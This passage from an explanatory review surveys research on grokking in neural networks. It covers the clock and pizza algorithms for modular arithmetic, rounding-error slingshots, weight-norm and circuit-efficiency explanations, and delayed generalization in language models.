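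The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits from each of this network's main circles. The clock formula explained about 75%, even though it left out a factor essential to the pizza algorithm. Finding the expected waves in the logits is therefore not enough to identify how a network produced them.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by, but a neuron can still respond to a group of answers that are close together on its frequency's circle,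 which they call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and combining several frequencies identifies the correct one.

Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained fit this well. They also found that networks with one layer of neurons use every frequency, while networks that have more layers or learn their own embeddings use far fewer. This may explain why He and colleagues' small network kept every frequency while the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied kept only a few.

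This supports weak universality, but partly because the description is so general. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. Two networks can therefore fit the description and still combine *a* and *b* differently.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not occur naturally. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and examined the signals entering neurons that shared a frequency. In a true clock, these signals would form a circle, because every pair of inputs with the same sum would land on the same point. In both networks they formed a filled disc, as expected for the pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two attention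 designs also produced nearly identical patterns.

Their networks added modulo 59, so the results do not directly overturn what Nanda and colleagues measured in a network that adds modulo 113. The results do make it less likely that trainable attention usually leads to the clock. The dispute is about how the networks combine *a* and *b*, not whether they use a few frequencies.

### Multiplication in disguise

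Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to be an exception, because earlier studies had found that they used all the frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) found that the order in which researchers listed the numbers had hidden the pattern.

For any prime modulus, some number has powers that run through all the nonzero numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, starting from exponent 0. The discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent that produces it, so 2 has the logarithm 2 and 6 has the logarithm 3. These logarithms add up to 5, and the fifth power of 3 is 5. This matches the product 2 × 6 = 12, which is 5 modulo 7. Multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo 7 is therefore addition modulo 6 with the numbers relabeled.

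Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113, using the same architecture and training settings as Nanda and colleagues. None of the 512 neurons responded mainly to one frequency when the numbers were in their usual order, but 496 did when the numbers were ordered by discrete logarithm. In that ordering, the embedding had four key frequencies. The mechanism appeared in about 80% of random seeds.

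The two orderings describe the same weights, so one method's failure to find a simple structure in a network does not mean the network has none. The result also bears on the original grokking experiment, since division modulo 97 is subtraction of discrete logarithms. But Nguyen's evidence consists of patterns in the embedding and neurons, and the pizza algorithm shows that such patterns do not establish that the network adds the logarithms with the clock algorithm's trigonometry.

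### Addition in large language models

Large language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else in their training data, and researchers have found less tidy mechanisms in them than in the small networks. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) builds on work by Nikankin and colleagues, who described arithmetic in these models as a "bag of heuristics". Some neurons respond when a number falls within a certain range, others to digit patterns or to results with a particular remainder. The remainder neurons resemble the periodic neurons of the small networks, but they are only one of several types.

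Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. They ranked neurons by how much each affected the answer and found a small set that mattered in all three formats. They then looked for calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the errors.

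This is evidence that a model uses the same neurons however the problem is written. It is weaker evidence about how those neurons calculate, because the team studied only the later layers, starting around the point where a simple linear classifier could already read the answer from the model's activations. The copied activations may therefore have carried a finished answer rather than repaired a calculation.

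Naganna and colleagues also mention competing explanations, including Kantamneni and Tegmark's 2025 proposal that geometric representations of numbers support arithmetic. This proposal is closer to the circles found in the small networks. But as in the dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms, a geometric representation doesn't settle which algorithm a model uses, because the model can combine the numbers in more than one way.

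The tests are also harder to apply to language models than the ideas are. Wu and colleagues could check their guarantees against every possible input, which nobody can do for a language model. Ablation is also harder to interpret. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that a language model's outputs come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability, and that different combinations of them may each be enough for the same task. If so, removing a mechanism that normally contributes to an answer may change little, because others can make up for it. In the small addition network, though, removing any one of the key frequencies clearly increased the loss.

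## Experiments on why generalization comes late

To find out why networks generalize late, researchers changed the optimizer, the size of the weights, the amount of data and the precision of the arithmetic, then checked whether networks grokked sooner, later or not at all. Knowing the algorithm a finished network uses does not explain why the network took so long to learn it. Progress measures track the change as it happens, but they don't show what would have happened under different conditions.

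### Slingshots

The million-step run in the original paper used no weight decay, so something else must have moved that network toward the general rule. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, looked for it in nearly the same setup, a two-layer transformer that learned modular division with Adam. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but validation accuracy began to improve only after 100,000 steps. During the wait, the team saw a repeating cycle, which they called the slingshot:

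1. The network gets every training example right, and the weights of its last layer grow quickly. The features, which are the activations that feed into this layer, barely change.
2. The training loss spikes, and the network gets some training examples wrong again.
3. The last layer stops growing and the features change rapidly. Validation accuracy often jumps at this point.

Without weight decay, grokking almost always came with a slingshot. The team tested the connection by changing epsilon, a small constant in Adam. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so that weights with small gradients still move, and adds epsilon to the average to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. With epsilon at its usual value of 0.00000001, the network went through several slingshots and grokked. Larger values produced fewer slingshots and later grokking. At 0.00001, the network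 had no slingshots and did not grok, even after 500,000 steps.

This is better evidence than timing alone, but it doesn't show that slingshots cause grokking. Late in training the gradients are tiny, so a larger epsilon makes every update smaller, which could prevent grokking directly. The team also hadn't established why the cycle occurs, but suggested that the weights grow until the loss becomes too sharply curved for the optimizer to handle.

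### The rounding error behind the spikes

Later work traced the spikes to how computers round numbers when calculating the loss. In the 32-bit format common in training, adding anything smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) found that this rounding matters once a network is very confident.

Suppose there are three possible answers, with a logit of 9 for the right one and −9 for each of the others. The calculation then goes wrong as follows:

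1. To avoid enormous numbers, the software subtracts the largest logit from all three, which leaves 0, −18 and −18.
2. It takes the exponential of each, which gives 1 for the right answer and about 0.000000015 for each wrong one.
3. It adds them up. The sum should be 1.00000003, but it rounds to 1.
4. The right answer's probability is therefore exactly 1, and the loss is exactly zero. The gradient for its logit is the probability minus 1, so that is zero too.

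The gradients for the wrong answers survive, because the software never has to add them to 1:

| Gradient, in billionths | Right answer | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −30.5 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 0 |
| As computed | 0 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 30.5 |

Prieto and colleagues called this error Softmax Collapse, after the softmax formula that turns logits into probabilities. In networks they trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay, generalization stopped when the collapse began. The collapse began later with 64-bit numbers and earlier with less training data, sometimes before the network had generalized at all. When the team replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, networks that had been stuck at chance accuracy grokked, still without weight decay.

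They did not establish that the collapse causes slingshots. Liu, Cao and colleagues did so in *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026). The spikes disappeared when the team kept the network in 32-bit numbers and computed only the loss in 64-bit, and also when they kept the 32-bit loss but adjusted the gradients to sum to zero again.

According to Liu and colleagues, the leftover gradients make the output weights drift in a common direction. The features drift in the opposite direction, and each drift speeds up the other, which explains the rapid growth at the start of a slingshot. Eventually the model becomes uncertain enough about some training example for the right answer's gradient to reappear. By then Adam's running average is close to zero, so dividing by it produces an update about 50 times larger than the last, and the loss jumps to the level of random guessing. Raising epsilon to 0.00001 prevents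 the spikes because it limits how much Adam can amplify a returning gradient.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, corrected the loss code. Their version calculates the right answer's gradient as minus the sum of the other answers' gradients, so it never loses a tiny number by adding it to 1. This also removed the slingshots. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, all five networks grokked faster with the corrected code, and average test accuracy was 100%, compared with 94% for the standard code.

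Five runs are few for a comparison like this. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, found that using a different number of processor threads, which alters the order of additions, changed whether the model grokked in 49 of 300 runs, though the average rate did not detectably change. But Barron and colleagues also got 100% from the standard code when it used 64-bit numbers, which suggests that the difference came from rounding rather than luck.

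The spikes are not always harmful. In the division network that Liu and colleagues trained, test accuracy rose a step with each spike and eventually reached 100%. Barron and colleagues argue that the effect depends on what else controls the size of the weights. Some networks apply LayerNorm, which rescales activations to a standard size, just before the output layer. In these networks, enlarging the weights before the LayerNorm leaves the logits unchanged but makes each update smaller relative to the weights. A spike that enlarges the weights therefore acts like a cut in the learning rate, which can help late in training. Weight decay already controls the size of the weights, so in networks that use it the spikes only hinder training.

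Without LayerNorm or weight decay, a spike can be destructive. One network learning *a*² + *b*² modulo 97 had reached 61% test accuracy when a spike cut it to 23%. With the corrected code, accuracy rose smoothly to 85%. Liu and colleagues instead suggest that the helpful spikes knock the network out of its current solution and let training resume elsewhere. It isn't clear which explanation is right.

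### Weights that are too large

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, looked for the cause of late generalization in the weight norm. They trained networks at many fixed weight norms, rescaling the weights after every step to keep the norm constant. The training loss formed an L when plotted against the norm. It was high when the weights were too small to fit the data and almost zero at larger norms. The test loss formed a U, with its lowest point at an intermediate norm.

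A network whose norm is well above that point can quickly find weights that fit the training data but do not generalize. The training loss is then almost flat, so its gradients no longer move the network much. Only weight decay keeps shrinking the norm, at a rate proportional to its current size:

w(t) = w0 × exp(−γt)

Here w0 is the starting norm, γ is the strength of weight decay, and *t* is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If networks generalize at a norm wc, the delay is the time at which w(t) = wc. Solving for it gives

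t = ln(w0/wc)/γ

Cutting γ from 1 to 0.03 should therefore lengthen the delay about 33-fold. The starting norm matters less because the delay depends on its logarithm. Going from twice wc to four times wc only doubles the delay. The team tested the prediction about γ over this range by training a small network to imitate another. The time to fit the training data did not depend on weight decay, while the time to generalize was inversely proportional to it. The same relationship roughly held for a transformer learning addition modulo 113.

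Networks that learn arithmetic grok even with ordinary starting weights, and the team attributed this to memorization. The weight norm rose while the transformer memorized and fell as it generalized. When the team held the norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value, training and test accuracy improved together and the delay in generalization almost vanished.

Without weight decay, the formula predicts an infinite delay. But Prieto and colleagues' modified softmax produced grokking without weight decay while the norm increased substantially, so grokking does not require a falling norm. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites an earlier demonstration of the same result by Kumar and colleagues on modular addition.

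*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. In the small networks it studied, trained on modular addition, the weight norm controlled how fast grokking happened but did not determine whether it could happen. For a given weight decay, the norm at which the networks grokked varied by only 1–2% across different amounts of training data. That value was not a threshold they had to reach, because they still grokked when the team held the norm above or below it throughout training. Raising the held norm by a tenth of that value roughly doubled the time they took. LayerNorm changed the effect, because it weakens the link between the size of the weights and the size of the outputs.

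### Grokking outside arithmetic

*Omnigrok* also reported grokking on ordinary data. The team trained a network on 1,000 of the 60,000 images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and started it with enlarged weights. The network soon fit the training images but generalized much later. A network trained on 1,000 film reviews, with starting weights six times the usual size, fit its data within 100 steps but did not start to generalize until about step 1,000. For a network trained on 200 molecules, with starting weights three times the usual size, the test loss dropped sharply at around 10,000 steps. The networks trained on reviews and molecules did not grok when they started with ordinary weights.

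These experiments show that the delay doesn't depend on anything peculiar to arithmetic. But the researchers had to change a lot to produce it, and *Omnigrok* calls the oversized weights "a bit artificial". In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue more broadly that grokking is an edge case with little relevance to practical training, and that solving it as an isolated puzzle may be of little use. They do think grokking can help researchers test broad theories of how networks learn.

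Prieto and colleagues further support the objection. They replaced the usual separate symbol for each number with a random 14-digit binary code. The shorter codes made the examples harder to memorize, and training and test accuracy on modular addition rose together. Even the standard grokking task therefore produces delayed generalization only under certain conditions.

Delayed generalization is harder to judge in language models, because they usually see most of their training text only once and so have no fixed set of examples to fit perfectly and then keep training on. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it had become low and stable, and matched groups of these texts with similar benchmark questions. Performance on the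 questions improved well after the loss on the matching texts had leveled off. The delay differed from group to group, and they found no single jump across the whole model.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the delay may not come from pretraining alone, and that they defined grokking using only training loss, with no validation set. Muckatira and colleagues trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters and tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. They separated the test pairs by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. On five of six grammatical patterns, the models reached 80% accuracy sooner on pairs whose key phrase had appeared than on the others.

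The lag was longer than random splits of the same size would produce. But phrases that appear in a training corpus are probably more common, and may be easier for other reasons. The models were also still early in training, and had not reached a point where they fitted all their training data but stayed at chance on everything else. Both studies found delays between learning familiar text and performing well on related material, but not the long, complete separation that made the original grokking result surprising.

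### Competition between circuits

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain the delay by comparing the efficiency of memorizing and generalizing circuits. They define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm. Larger logits on the right answers lower the training loss, while weight decay penalizes large weights. When two circuits both fit the training data, training therefore tends to strengthen the more efficient one and weaken the other.

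On this account, three ingredients are enough for grokking:

1. A generalizing circuit and a memorizing circuit both do well on the training data.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalizing circuit takes longer to learn.

The team showed this in a simulation with two adjustable lookup tables in place of circuits. The test loss fell late when all three ingredients were present, immediately when both tables learned at the same speed, and not at all when the generalizing table was less efficient.

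Only memorization gets more complex with each added example, so a memorizing circuit should become less efficient as the dataset grows, while a generalizing circuit's efficiency should not change. At some critical dataset size the two should be equally efficient, and below that size the memorizing circuit should be more efficient. Varma and colleagues derived four predictions from this and tested them with transformers that learned addition modulo 113.

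"Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency" first compared the efficiency of memorizing and generalizing networks across dataset sizes. Training on random answers produced networks that only memorized. As predicted, the efficiency of these networks fell as the dataset grew, while that of generalizing networks stayed the same.

The next two predictions concerned a reversal that the team called ungrokking. They trained networks on all the pairs until test accuracy was perfect, then continued training on a small subset. If the subset is below the critical size, memorization is more efficient again, so the network should lose the ability to generalize. Accuracy on the pairs left out of the subset did fall to nearly zero, though the network had seen no new examples. As predicted, final accuracy dropped sharply as the subset shrank, and the strength of weight decay made almost no difference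 to it. Ungrokking also occurred on other arithmetic and permutation tasks.

The fourth prediction was semi-grokking, a late rise to middling accuracy when the circuits are about equally efficient. The team trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least 6 clearly ended this way. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalized fully. Semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory also allowed for one circuit to dominate completely.

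The experiments depended on the reverse-engineering work. To identify networks that only generalized, Varma and colleagues measured how much of the logits consisted of the cosine waves that Nanda and colleagues had found, and required more than 95%. They had no similar description of memorization, so they treated the remainder as memorized. This method would not work well for a network that uses the pizza algorithm, because the waves come from the clock algorithm and only partly fit that network's logits. The method would count the rest of the network's calculation as memorization.

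Other results suggest the critical size is not fixed. Networks that ungrokked to about 70% accuracy had 800–1,000 training pairs, while a semi-grokking network needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues called the concept of a critical size oversimplified, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. They also could not explain why the generalizing circuit takes longer to learn.

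Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested the role of speed by separately measuring how long transformers took to memorize random answers and how long they took to generalize on modular division. Small models generalized before they could have memorized, and showed no delay. Larger models memorized faster, and consistent grokking began near the size at which memorization became faster than generalization. The two sizes did not match exactly, but the result supports the idea that the delay depends on which solution a network reaches first.

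### How the explanations fit together

The explanations based on *Omnigrok* and circuit efficiency are compatible. Oversized starting weights make a network memorize quickly but generalize slowly, and this difference in speed is the third of Varma and colleagues' ingredients. The accounts differ on arithmetic, where *Omnigrok* attributes slow generalization to growth in the weight norm during memorization, while Varma and colleagues suspect another cause.

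Both rely on weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that ordinary gradient descent may also favor generalizing circuits, but more weakly. In the precision studies, networks grokked without weight decay once rounding error was eliminated, which makes this more plausible. Those studies also suggest another reason for the delay. After a network fits its training data, most of each update scales up the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any answers. When Prieto and colleagues removed that part of the update, networks generalized without the usual delay. Weight decay may therefore help by limiting this growth as well as by favoring efficient circuits.

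The slingshot explanation needs correcting. Thilak and colleagues were right that the spikes accompany grokking in some networks without weight decay, but the spikes come from a rounding error and grokking does not require them. Most of Varma and colleagues' networks grokked without slingshots. Even so, slingshots probably contributed to the original million-step run, whose setup Thilak and colleagues closely followed. Repeating that run with the corrected loss code would show how much of its delay was due to rounding.
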